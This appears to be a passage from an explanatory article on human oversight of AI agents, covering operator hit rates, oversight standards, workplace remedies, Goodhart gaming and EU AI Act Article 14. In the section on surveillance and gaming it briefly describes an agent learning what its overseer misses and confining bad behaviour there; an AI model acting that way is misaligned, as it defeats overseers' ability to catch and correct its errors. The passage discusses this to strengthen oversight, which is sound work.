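| Carla | 600 | 520 | 83 | 1,203 |
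| David | 3,000 | 600 | 83 | 3,683 |

Carla saves the organisation about 30 hours, while David's oversight is worse than none.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards. Under the lowest, a person only has to take over when the agent fails, and under the next she has to detect its errors. The highest is synergy, where person and agent together do better than either alone. To test for synergy, an organisation has to give the same kind of cases to the person, the agent and the pair. The clinician and the AI that read chest X-rays together showed no synergy.

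Tests also have to match the conditions of real work. If operators have two minutes per case in a trial and ten seconds in practice, the trial will overestimate their hit rate.

Some failures don't appear in any single case. An agent that ranks university applicants might give a plausible reason for every decision and still reject too many people from one group. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight from two other kinds. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system, while compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. If an operator corrects the same mistake every week and nobody fixes the agent, she is doing her job well but the organisation is failing at systemic oversight.

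They also turned their framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on four uses of AI. In the hiring example, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the checking to the other. Finding this before an agent goes into service is useful, but a completed template doesn't show that anyone catches errors.

### What can an organisation change?

Mitchell and colleagues list organisational remedies, partly because they worry that overseeing agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. The evidence they draw on varies.

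| Remedy | What it involves | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Ending long sessions before attention fades | Research on rest and vigilance |
| Rotation | Moving people between tasks, or between work with and without the agent | A 1996 study of task allocation and the monitoring of automation |
| Shifts | Dividing long or high-stakes oversight among several people | Duty and rest rules for flight crews |
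| Practice without the agent | Regularly doing the underlying task by hand | Proposed in response to evidence of skill loss |
| Role separation | Keeping people who benefit from an approval from giving it | Proposed |
| Incentives | Dropping output targets and rewarding careful checking | Proposed |

Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of any of these remedies with people who oversee AI agents. They also recommend training people to judge AI output critically. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training can get better at spotting them later, but note that the benefits of training have been inconsistent across studies. An organisation with enough staff could run its own test of rotation by randomly choosing which teams rotate, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

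Role separation involves a trade-off. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. If the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to invite candidates who look weaker, her two duties conflict. A separate overseer would have more fitting intentions but might know less about the job. In the individual-support role, a separate overseer would also know less than the user about what the user wants, so separate review is better reserved for actions that could harm other people.

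Accountability can also backfire. An operator who must file a report each time she rejects an agent's action may approve actions she doubts. One solution would be to ask operators to explain a random sample of approvals as well as rejections, so that rejecting an action doesn't always mean more paperwork.

Better job design may improve oversight where rules don't. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops and research on work design, argues that although designers can't stop someone with bad intentions from overseeing badly, they can make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating.

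### Surveillance and gaming

Several of these measures monitor employees. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that recording how long people take and how often they disagree is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the records to judge performance. They leave open how best to handle this. Pooling results by team or firmly prohibiting their use in appraisals would reduce the risk, but the organisation would then have less information about who needs help.

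A measure also becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target, because they change their behaviour to suit it (Goodhart's law). David would already satisfy a manager who wanted 3% of actions rejected. If the manager measures review time, he can leave the window open, and if the manager measures only how many planted errors he catches, he can learn what they look like. An operator who rejected all 1,000 actions would have a perfect hit rate, so any score has to include false alarms.

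Agents might exploit the same gaps. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could confine its bad behaviour to those areas. Training an agent on records of what each operator misses could teach it to do this, so those records should stay out of training data.

### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, oversight of some AI systems will soon be a legal duty. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the 2024 text that Sterz and colleagues analysed, the provider has to enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

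- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people.

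According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2026 (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, 2026).

Many agents will fall outside these rules. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. Their classification depends on whether they are part of certain regulated products or intended for one of eight listed areas, such as justice or access to education. An agent that decides university admissions would probably qualify as high-risk, while the traveller's flight agent would not. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

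For an agent that does qualify, the measures could provide evidence on most of the five points. Planted errors and situation awareness probes test whether people can monitor the system and interpret its output. A drill can test whether they can stop it in time. Awareness of automation bias is easier to show but is weaker evidence that oversight works, since many of the life-support students accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning to check.

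No set of scores could establish that oversight is effective, because the text gives no minimum hit rate or maximum number of false alarms. Sterz and colleagues expect technical standards to reduce the uncertainty, but courts will still have to decide whether oversight was effective in a particular case. The law also has little that directly matches their condition that overseers have fitting intentions, so an organisation might satisfy most of the list while paying its overseers to approve quickly.

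*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course. It would give Carla and David the same result, since they have the same button and may have taken the same course. A trial with planted errors could tell them apart, but a provider's trial before sale would involve different people and workloads from the deployer's, so the deployer would need to run its own.
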